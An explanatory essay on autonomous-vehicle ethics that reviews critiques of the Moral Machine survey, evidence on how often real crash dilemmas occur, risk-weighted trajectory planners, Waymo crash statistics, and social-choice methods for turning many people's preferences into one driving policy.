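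In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only structural features, such as saving more people and preferring not to swerve. The other also used personal features, including age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9 per cent of the votes. But this was also a forced choice, and the personal features came as a package. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but objected to favouring the rich had to accept both or reject both. The result is good evidence against using all the personal features together, but much weaker evidence about age alone.

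### The missing word

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team agree that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but they argue that this applies to the new surveys too. They point out that the word "kill" is missing from the third answer in the first study. It would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", but this sounds much worse.

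They place the second study's wording somewhere between these two. On half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The reply attributes this to the wording, but some of the drop may be due to a change in participants. The first study used matched samples from two countries, while the second recruited Americans, with an average age of 35, through Amazon's task marketplace. Support for ignoring gender fell by only about five points, so the missing word cannot explain most of that support.

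Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have expressed a wish for equal treatment indirectly. Every dilemma involved at least two considerations, so a visitor who thought age should not count could have decided by the traffic signals or the car's course. If millions of visitors had done this, the researchers write, the preference for the young would have vanished from the results and age would have ranked last of the nine considerations.

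That would have required nearly everyone to ignore age. Suppose there were only two kinds of visitor, those who ignored age and those who always spared the younger group, and that all of them judged equally many dilemmas. The ones who ignored age would spare each group half the time and contribute an effect of 0. The others would contribute an effect of 1. If q is the share who ignored age, the average effect is

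q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

The published effect for age was 0.49, which gives q = 0.51. More than a million of the 2.3 million visitors could have ignored age completely, and sparing the young would still have been one of the three strongest preferences. For gender, where the effect was 0.12, up to 88 per cent could have ignored it. These are upper limits, because the other visitors are unlikely to have all favoured the same side every time. But the averages do not rule out that many visitors wanted equal treatment.

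The same calculation is also a problem for the other side. It implies, on these assumptions, that at least 49 per cent of visitors leaned towards the young, but fewer than a quarter of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study rejected equal treatment of young and old when they could choose it. Differences between the samples may explain part of this gap. The rest probably comes from people who use age when they have to choose but would rather cars ignored it.

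Awad and colleagues consider two explanations for such differences. The two methods may imperfectly measure the same settled preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent, so that each method brings out a different part of them. The second explanation would fit the unstable answers in the kidney studies.

### Half a million people with sliders

The team also had unpublished data from people who could choose equality. After the 13 dilemmas, the site invited visitors to explain their decisions by moving nine sliders, one for each preference. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. A visitor who wanted the car to treat young and old equally could put the slider in the middle. The midpoint had no text, so the words "kill" and "equally" could not influence the answer.

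Awad and colleagues analysed the final positions for 585,531 people. For four of the nine preferences, the most common position was away from the middle, with visitors clearly favouring humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally. For another four, namely gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course, the most common position was equality. These four preferences had also been weak in the dilemmas.

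Status was the only attribute on which visitors' answers clearly differed between the dilemmas and the sliders. In the dilemmas, they spared people of higher status in about two thirds of decisions, but on the sliders they preferred to treat people of higher and lower status equally. The team suggests that the dilemmas exposed an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. Bigman and Gray had described the same pattern, and here it appears in the Moral Machine's own data.

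The evidence for the other eight preferences is less independent than it looks, because the site started each slider at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the dilemmas they had just completed, rather than in the middle. A visitor who had spared the young several times found the age slider already set towards the baby. They could leave it there without effort, but moving it to the middle meant correcting the site's account of their choices.

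More than 99 per cent of the people in the data moved at least one slider, but they may not have checked all nine. The number who moved each slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. For the slider that the fewest people moved, about two thirds of the final positions were the site's own estimates.

The team therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This is a better test, but it left out anyone who wanted equal treatment and didn't move the slider because it was already in the middle. The starting position may also have influenced people who did move a slider, since they might have stopped after a small correction.

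The result for status is more convincing because visitors had to move the sliders away from their starting positions to produce it. The result for age agrees with the starting positions, so it is hard to say how much evidence it adds to the original choices. Starting the sliders at random positions would have settled this.

### How not to decide

Suppose everyone agreed to treat men and women equally. A car with failed brakes is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. The programmer cannot work out from the agreement which way the car should go.

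Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, try to fix this weakness in the earlier surveys, one of which was Bigman's own. They replace "equality" with the philosopher Bernard Gert's concept of impartiality. A choice is impartial in this sense if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal features, has no influence on it. Excluding those features doesn't determine what the car should do, so a programmer needs a further rule.

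The car could follow any of several impartial rules. It could stay on course, in which case the woman dies. It could choose at random, which gives the man and the woman the same chance of surviving. Or it could alternate between staying on course and swerving each time this situation arises. But these rules are not all equal in a stronger sense, since staying on course gives the woman no chance merely because she happened to be in the way.

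The rules can also give different results in the same crash. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. Under a rule against swerving, both die. Choosing at random among the three options gives a one in three chance that both die. A rule to save as many lives as possible requires swerving but doesn't determine the direction. The best impartial policy here combines two rules. The car first rules out the option that kills both, then chooses at random between the other two.

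Some people would define impartiality less strictly, to let a car consider morally relevant differences. Sparing a doctor rather than a criminal might then count as impartial, on the grounds that doctors do more for society. But the programmer would still face the original dispute about which differences matter.

Paulo and colleagues questioned 102 people online in November 2023 to find out whether the choice of impartial rule affects people's answers. The three dilemmas were between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant saw every dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. All the options stated who would die, which removed the main objection to the 2019 wording.

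Participants chose the impartial rule in 68 per cent of cases overall. They chose it 76 per cent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to choose at random and 61 per cent when it was to alternate. How the victims differed affected the choice much more than which rule was offered. Participants chose an impartial rule in 90 per cent of cases about gender and 74 per cent of cases about status. In cases about age, they did so only 41 per cent of the time and saved the child the other 59 per cent.

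Staying on course was popular in this study, although the Moral Machine's visitors had shown almost no preference for it. On the website, people weighed it against the victims' ages and numbers. Here it was a way to avoid choosing between victims, and people may like it better for that purpose. Some participants may also have chosen it because they think steering a car into someone is worse than letting it hit whoever is already in its path. They would count as impartial even if impartiality was not their reason. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test impartiality only in combination with some rule, so this problem is hard to avoid.

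### Leaving it to chance

Random choice is the fairest of these rules in one respect, because nobody's chances depend on where they were standing. But when the groups differ in size, it leads to more deaths on average. If a car must hit either one person or three, tossing a coin gives everyone the same chance of survival, but more people die on average than if it always spared the larger group.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans what an empty self-driving car should do if it must kill either one pedestrian or two, and offered a 50–50 random draw as a third answer. Of these, 67.6 per cent said the car should kill the one, and 30.6 per cent chose the draw. Most respondents therefore still preferred to save more lives when they could choose a draw, though a substantial minority would give this up to avoid choosing a victim.

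The researchers had first tried a version with real consequences, in a German laboratory. Students earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one stranger or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose at random. Of the 52 students who made a hypothetical choice, 35 per cent left it to the computer, compared with 46 per cent of the 50 whose choice was real. With such small groups, a difference of 11 points could easily be due to chance, and losing an hour's wages is far less serious than dying. Still, the experiment is one of the few pieces of evidence about what people do when their choice has real consequences for someone else.

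Another 72 students rated the morality of the three decisions. Half gave their highest rating to the person who used the random draw, and 46 per cent to the person who took the money from one stranger to spare two, so randomising was not just a way to avoid the question. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, found a similar split in opinion. Respondents were slightly more likely to prefer decisions based on ethical rules, but they judged random decisions the most just.

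Random selection was more popular when neither outcome was clearly better. Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked 372 Americans about software that could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance. Just over half wanted the software to choose at random.

*Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reports an Australian survey in which Rafiee left out personal features. Random selection was the most popular answer in five of six crashes, but he described it as a choice among "feasible and justified outcomes", which makes the option sound as attractive as the 2019 promise to treat lives equally did. In the sixth crash, most participants chose an option that would injure a motorcyclist but kill no one.

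### Outrage at deliberate choices

The psychologists Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara also criticise the Moral Machine's forced choices in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), where they measured people's outrage at different kinds of programming. According to Paulo and colleagues, participants were morally outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, such as the elderly or the young, even when it was not the group they favoured. They were less outraged by cars that selected victims at random.

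De Freitas and Cikara conclude that people prefer random choice to deliberate selection. Paulo and colleagues think people like random choice for its impartiality, since it was the only impartial policy on offer. Their own finding that staying on course was more popular than random choice supports this reading.

The outrage results matter for the team's argument from acceptance because someone who would click to spare a child may still be appalled by a manufacturer that programs its cars to kill pensioners. If so, a company that followed the Moral Machine's majority on age could provoke the rejection it was trying to prevent.

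Other research suggests that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm does it than when a human does (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). This doesn't contradict De Freitas and Cikara, who compared one machine with another. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) suggest that people are angrier with humans because they suspect humans of discriminating on purpose. People would probably also suspect intent behind a rule about age in a car's software, because somebody must have written it.

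### The age question in different words

The surveys differ in their participants and wording, so they can only be compared roughly. Some preferences hardly change between surveys, while others reverse. The first three columns of figures show the share of answers that favoured equal or impartial treatment.

| Feature | "Treat equally", 2019 | Killing mentioned, 2019 | Specific rule, 2023 | Most common slider position |
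|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality |
| Status | Most common answer | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality |
| Fitness | Most common answer | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality |
| Obeying the law | Most common answer | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Favour the lawful |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favour the young |

People consistently preferred equal treatment on gender, status and fitness when they could choose it. The preferences for women, executives and athletes in the Moral Machine results are therefore poor evidence of how people want cars to behave. The preference for saving more lives is better supported, since it was the leading answer in the dilemmas, on the sliders and in both surveys that offered an alternative. The preference for humans over pets appeared in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not test it.

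People sometimes put another consideration ahead of saving more lives. In one of Rafiee's crash scenarios, a car would hit either five pedestrians who were crossing illegally or one innocent cyclist. Once he set aside the random option, participants preferred the car to hit the pedestrians. He had told them that the law would allow this, which may have encouraged them, but the result suggests that people care about who caused the danger as well as how many will die. It is less clear whether they want a car to act on this, because support for sparing law-abiding people also changed with the wording in 2019.

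Age is the hardest case. When people could only choose between saving children and saving the elderly, most saved children, as the Moral Machine's visitors had. When they could also choose to have cars treat both equally, 77.3 per cent did. That share fell to 61.1 per cent when the wording mentioned killing, and to 41.2 per cent when participants had to choose a specific rule and read who would die under it. The last figure comes from only 102 people and could be wrong by nearly ten points, but that is far too little to explain the 36-point drop from the first.

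The last wording describes what the car would actually do, but it also gives participants another reason to refuse. Someone who wanted cars to ignore age might dislike alternation or coin-tossing even more than favouring the child. The vaguer wording has the opposite fault, because people can support equality without accepting any of the ways to achieve it.

Bonnefon and colleagues, who helped create the Moral Machine, now argue that a public consensus should hold across different experimental designs before anyone uses it to settle a disagreement among experts. In these surveys, ignoring gender meets that standard, but sparing the young does not, although the team once listed it among the building blocks of machine ethics.

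## Do such accidents matter for how real cars are programmed?

Even a preference that stayed the same however the question was worded would be useless if no car ever had to act on it. Many engineers and philosophers suspect that no car will. They doubt that accident dilemmas happen often enough to matter, that a car could recognise one, and that the way engineers write software would allow them to use the public's answers.

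### A car that could choose could usually brake

Most drivers will never be in a fatal crash, let alone one that gives them time to choose between victims. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that self-driving cars will not face such a choice either. As Keeling (2019) summarises his reasoning in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car moving fast enough to be in one will probably lack the control to carry out its choice.

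Stopping distances support him at city speeds. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road, stops in about 14 metres from 50 kilometres per hour and about 55 metres from 100. Swerving also uses tyre grip that would otherwise be available for braking, which is one reason why *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* brings vehicle dynamics into the debate. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that cars should not swerve in these dilemmas even if it is permissible to divert a trolley.

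The Moral Machine avoids all this by making the brakes fail. Dilemmas can also arise when the brakes work. Keeling describes one in which a bus veers into the car's lane on a narrow bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. So the objection establishes only that dilemmas are rare.

### What the car can know

A car's software might estimate a 90 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a 70 per cent chance that a pedestrian there would step into the road. Together, these give a 63 per cent chance that someone will be in the way. The software could not reliably tell whether that person is an executive or a homeless woman, so it could not use the Moral Machine's results about social status. It could more easily count people and check the traffic signal, and it could guess age from height.

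Nobody can predict with certainty who will die, either. In comparable crashes, a 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk person about twice as likely as a sober one. A car that could tell people's ages and was programmed only to minimise expected deaths would therefore hit the younger person, all else being equal. Most Moral Machine visitors chose the opposite, although both policies sound like ways of protecting life.

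Engineers normally write a planning objective rather than a ranked list of victims. The objective is a formula that scores the paths a car could take over the next few seconds, and the car follows the path with the best score until it plans again. Much of the software that provides the formula's inputs learns from data instead of following written rules. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that people who understand the mathematics of this learning will see many design choices that matter more morally than the trolley problem.

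Keeling partly accepts this objection. He thinks it rules out crash programs that take a fully described dilemma as input and return the permitted actions, because no real car will have such a description.

### The case for asking anyway

Awad and colleagues reply that cars need a rule even if such dilemmas are rare. They also point out that nobody knows how often human drivers face them, because drivers who die in crashes cannot report having faced one, and survivors may not have realised that they had a choice. The reply is fair, but "brake in a straight line" is also a rule, and a regulator could adopt it to cover the rare cases without asking the public whom cars should spare.

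Keeling defends trolley cases on the grounds that imaginary cases can be relevant to real ones even if they never happen. The ideal gas law assumes particles without size, which no real gas has, yet it describes fairly well how pressure changes with temperature. Trolley cases similarly help identify which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into him. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, so something besides the amount of harm must count.

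He makes the same argument about uncertainty. An engineer who wants a car to choose the action with the best expected result has to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Sensors and crash data can supply the probabilities but, on Lin's argument, not the values. Cases whose outcomes are known for certain help people think about the values separately from the probabilities. This is a good defence of thinking about dilemmas, but it gives less support to the Moral Machine as a survey, because Keeling wants philosophers to extract principles from such cases, and a principle does not become more plausible when two million people's answers agree with it.

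The reply most directly relevant to real cars is that they distribute risk on every journey, even when nobody has to be hurt. Awad and colleagues mention this in one sentence.

### Passing between a cyclist and a lorry

Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* asks whether a car should drive closer to one cyclist to reduce its risk of hitting another car with four people in it. A similar case with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off.

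A self-driving car passes between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. If it stays in the centre of the gap, it hits the cyclist in 28 of every 100 million passes and the lorry in 60. Half of the collisions with cyclists seriously injure the cyclist, and a fifth of the collisions with lorries seriously injure the car's passenger, so 14 cyclists and 12 passengers are seriously injured. If the car moves 20 centimetres towards the lorry, it hits the cyclist in 14 of every 100 million passes and the lorry in 85, seriously injuring seven cyclists and 17 passengers. The table adds two more positions and leaves out the lorry driver, who is well protected.

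| Position of the car | Cyclists injured per 100 million passes | Passengers injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Centre | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| 20 cm towards the lorry | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| 40 cm towards the lorry | 4 | 26 | 30 |

On a single pass, moving 20 centimetres from the centre towards the lorry changes each person's risk by less than one in ten million. No passenger would notice, and no investigator could say afterwards that the car had sacrificed anyone. But over 100 million passes, a fleet that made this move would injure seven fewer cyclists and five more passengers.

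A company that cared only about its passengers would choose the first row, one that wanted to share the risk as equally as possible would choose the second, and one that wanted the fewest injuries would choose the third. Engineers have to choose some position, and even a car that always keeps to the centre distributes the risk in a particular way.

People may be more willing to accept risks of this size for others than certain death. In experiments on such choices, Krügel and Uhl found that participants did not simply want to avoid collisions and were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy may therefore be milder in ordinary traffic than in the surveys about sacrificing a passenger.

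### A published planner

Engineers have started to write these choices into software openly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a program that calculates the risk to each road user from each path the car could take. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

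The harm estimate uses mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle around them. It ignores age and gender. An important ingredient is how abruptly a collision changes each party's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, this is

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle and is riding at 5, her speed changes by about 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. A formula fitted to US crash records converts the change into a probability of serious injury.

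The planner first discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided that a safer one exists. A car behind a cyclist would stay there if overtaking were too dangerous. It then scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress towards the destination and risk, and picks the one with the lowest cost. If every path is too dangerous, only risk counts. The risk part of the score is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

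J_B is the average risk to all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, but never to zero. Somebody has to choose each weight w.

The lorry example shows how much depends on the weights. Per 100 million passes, the average risk is 13 in the centre, with a difference of 2 between the two people. Nearer the lorry, the average risk is 12 and the difference is 10. The worst possible harm is the same in both positions if the car's speed is the same. Let w_B be the weight on average risk and w_E the weight on the difference. Leaving responsibility aside, the weighted total is 13w_B + 2w_E in the centre and 12w_B + 10w_E nearer the lorry. The car chooses the lower total,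 so it stays in the centre whenever w_E is more than an eighth of w_B. The outcome for seven cyclists and five passengers depends on that ratio, and the Moral Machine's results do not establish what it should be.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish version did, while the car's own risk was similar. The results for simulated collisions were less clear, since pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with either version. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They could not test the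 responsibility rule, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that planners usually calculate risk from the car's perspective, and that minimising this risk may increase the risk as others see it. A manoeuvre that the software has planned in detail may look unpredictable to a cyclist.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk limit open, and say that they should come from a consensus among all road users. Their planner addresses the engineering part of the objection because it doesn't rely on dilemmas or on knowing anyone's status. But people must still set these numbers according to society's values, and few have ever thought about them.

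### What is known about cars on the road

Less is public about how commercial fleets make these trade-offs. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, received a patent in 2014 for a car that adjusts its position within its lane. Between a large truck and a small car, it would move closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, this would shift some risk from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who had not agreed to it. A second patent, from 2015, describes a car that is stuck behind a truck and cannot see the traffic light. Its software weighs the benefit of a better view against the small risk of changing lanes. These patents show what engineers considered, but cars on the road today may not work this way.

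The law blog LexBlog says Google's car gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. A strict order like this can go wrong if it ignores probabilities. A car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a gentle collision.

Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, notes that US regulators asked developers in 2016 to consider ethics but dropped the request from federal guidelines a year later, which left any specific standards to the industry.

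The cars' safety record is much better documented. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
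|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on an estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers never report. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers and ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often. The results varied widely between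 cities, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's cars seem to have benefited pedestrians and cyclists about as much as anyone else. This looks more like program A above, which cut deaths among passengers and cyclists by similar proportions, than program B, which saved almost no one but passengers. But we can't infer the weights in the software from this, because a car that rarely crashes can reduce everyone's risk even if it is programmed to favour its passengers in the dangerous situations that still occur.

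These counts also don't show whether any of the crashes was a dilemma, because they record the type of collision and the injuries but not what else the car could have done. They do set a rough upper limit on how often dilemmas happen, though it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271 million miles, mostly on city streets. An accident dilemma ends in a death by definition, so even if all three crashes were dilemmas, that would be about one per 90 million miles. At that rate, there could have been nearly 2,500 dilemmas in the 222 billion miles that people drove in the places and years of the IIHS study. The true number is probably far smaller, but an event that is rare for one driver can still happen many times across a fleet.

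### Does the Moral Machine put people off safer cars?

If self-driving cars prevent this many injuries, anything that discourages people from using them does harm. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, accuse the Moral Machine of doing this. They argue that most accidents come from ordinary human error, and that self-driving cars would prevent far more deaths than they caused even if they decided every dilemma wrongly. Yet in their view, the website has made dilemmas the first thing people associate with these cars, and has led them to believe they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family.

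Furey and Hill think this choice is an illusion that comes from showing people too few kinds of case. In one of their cases, a trolley is heading for five strangers, and you could divert it onto a track where it would kill your four children. Most people think you may refuse to divert it. In the other, which replaces the helmets in Lin's motorcycle example with seat belts, the choice that saves the most lives seems wrong. They conclude that buyers would not necessarily reject a moral car, since morality does not always require saving the most lives.

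The example of the children is weaker than it looks. Even if a parent may put her own children first, it does not follow that a manufacturer may do so for her, since the pedestrians have parents too. Some of the other criticisms are mistaken. Furey and Hill say the project does not control for the order of its cases, but the site shuffles them and the team checked for order effects. They also say it reveals only a preference for saving the most lives, but visitors clearly favoured pedestrians who obeyed the signal. A better criticism is that some pictures are ambiguous. Relatives of one of the two philosophers took the site's test and disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient.

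The timing also counts against the claim that the project is "largely responsible" for the conflict between the cars people consider moral and the cars they would buy, because Bonnefon and colleagues had found that conflict in 2015, before the website existed. Furey and Hill reply to a similar objection that if the confusion was already widespread, there is even more reason to correct it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the Moral Machine caused the conflict.

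As evidence that the site did damage, they note that public attention to the ethics of self-driving cars rose sharply around its launch, and that the site became the top Google result on the subject. This shows that people noticed the site, but not that it changed their willingness to ride in self-driving cars. A researcher could test this by having a random half of a group complete a session on the site, then asking everyone whether they would take a driverless taxi. The answer matters because, by Waymo's figures, there are about 310 more crashes with injuries for every 100 million miles that people drive themselves instead of using such a car.

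## How could millions of differing answers become one rule?

A car's software needs a single answer to each question about whom to protect, however many people its maker has consulted. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, for example, needs one weight for each kind of risk, and people will disagree about all of them. Rahwan suggests settling these disagreements with methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The theory also explains why simply counting votes may not work.

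### A majority against every rule

Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules for self-driving cars as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Save the most lives | Save children first | Never swerve |
| Group 2 | Save children first | Never swerve | Save the most lives |
| Group 3 | Never swerve | Save the most lives | Save children first |

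Groups 1 and 3 prefer saving the most lives to saving children first. Groups 1 and 2 prefer saving children first to never swerving. But groups 2 and 3 prefer never swerving to saving the most lives. So whichever rule a government adopts, two thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this in 1785.

Voting in rounds produces a winner, but whoever sets the order of the votes can choose which rule wins. If the first vote is between saving the most lives and saving children first, "never swerve" beats the winner of that vote in the second round. Starting with a different pair gives a different final winner, even though nobody has changed their mind.

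In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting rankings completely avoids such trouble. He considered methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. He showed that no such method can meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
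- There is no dictator whose preferences always become society's.

Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, as in each Moral Machine dilemma, where a majority vote works well unless there is a tie. Nor does the theorem imply that cycles are common. In the lorry example, each person might have a favourite position for the car and like other positions less the further they are from it. If everyone's favourites are then lined up from left to right, the middle one will not lose a majority vote to any other position. The theorem also concerns rankings, so a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid its conclusion.

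Another solution is to give up the second condition, as the Borda count does. With five options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on down to zero. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) give an example of the problem this can cause in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For every two voters, one from each half, x gets six points and y gets five, so x wins. If u and v become unavailable, x gets two points and y gets three, so y wins. A car using this method might switch from one path to another because two other paths, which it would not have taken anyway, were blocked.

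### A model of every voter

Noothigattu and colleagues, who included members of the Moral Machine team, built a system that avoids this problem and can choose an outcome in crashes nobody has voted on. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 each.

The first step was to collect these choices. The second was to estimate how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls, whether the victims were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. The model adds up the weighted features to give each outcome a score, and assumes that

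P(choose A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 0.5 gives 69 per cent and 2 gives 98 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model, which other researchers use for the same purpose, has a slightly different curve:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

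The formula in the kidney studies is a version of this.

In the third step, the researchers averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one, because a car would not have time to run every model before a crash. Finally, the system uses the average weights to score each outcome the car can still bring about, and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

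They proved that the choice of voting method no longer matters at this stage, provided the method treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. The outcome with the highest score is acceptable under any such method, including the Borda count and most other common ones. They also proved that, with the Borda count, removing a losing option can no longer change the winner.

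These guarantees hold because the summary gives every outcome a single score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle, even when the voters' majority preferences do. If researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers of the three groups above, it would give all three rules the same score. It would therefore predict an even split on every pair, although each pair divides the groups two to one.

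### What the system's accuracy measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary on 3,000 invented dilemmas. It agreed with a Borda count of the modelled voters in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore rarely changed the result, but the test did not measure how well the models represent the people.

Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. In a test with simulated voters whose true preferences were known, models based on 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice 84.3 per cent of the time with ten features, but only 74.6 per cent with 20. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone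 else's.

Averaging the weights also gives more influence to people whose choices are more consistent. If two voters would choose to swerve in a particular crash 80 per cent of the time, and a third would choose to stay on course 99 per cent of the time, then on average they would choose swerving in about 54 per cent of cases. But the formula converts their probabilities into score differences of 0.84, 0.84 and −2.33, which average −0.22, so the system stays on course even though two of the three voters usually prefer to swerve. The test results suggest that such reversals are rare among the modelled voters.

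### A minority that cares more

Giving strong preferences more influence has some merit. Suppose that, of the two car programs in Awad and colleagues' example, 80 per cent of the public slightly prefer program B, which saves almost no one but passengers. The other 20 per cent cycle to work and desperately want program A. A majority vote would choose B, and the cyclists would lose every time the question came up.

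If the first group's preference has a strength of 0.1 and the cyclists' has a strength of 1, the average favours A, because 0.2 × 1 is more than 0.8 × 0.1. But a model of people's choices measures how predictable they are, not how much they care. Someone with nothing at stake who follows a simple rule, such as always saving the child, will get larger weights than a cyclist who agonises over each case and answers less consistently.

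### Which policies does everyone accept?

Another approach lets minorities block policies they find unacceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which policies society can consent to, and leave the choice among those for later. They exclude a policy if too few people approve of it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better policy is available.

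They tested their methods on five datasets, including the Moral Machine's, where they treated 137 countries as the voters. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each country's answers, which gave each country 24 weights. The candidates were 100 policies, each a list of 24 random weights, and a country rated a policy by how closely the policy's weights matched its own. In half of the 60 runs, a country approved of the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies it rated highest. In the other half, it approved of any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas it had a strong opinion about.

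Under the rule they recommend, a group of voters can block a policy if none of them approves of it and

(size of the group) / (number of voters who approve) > 1 − m

where m is the share of all the policies that every member of the group prefers to this one. If 100 countries approve of a policy, 30 of the others can block it as long as they all rank more than 70 per cent of the policies above it. Ten countries would need to agree on more than 90 per cent. If fewer than half of the 137 countries approve, the opponents outnumber the supporters and can block the policy even if they agree on nothing else.

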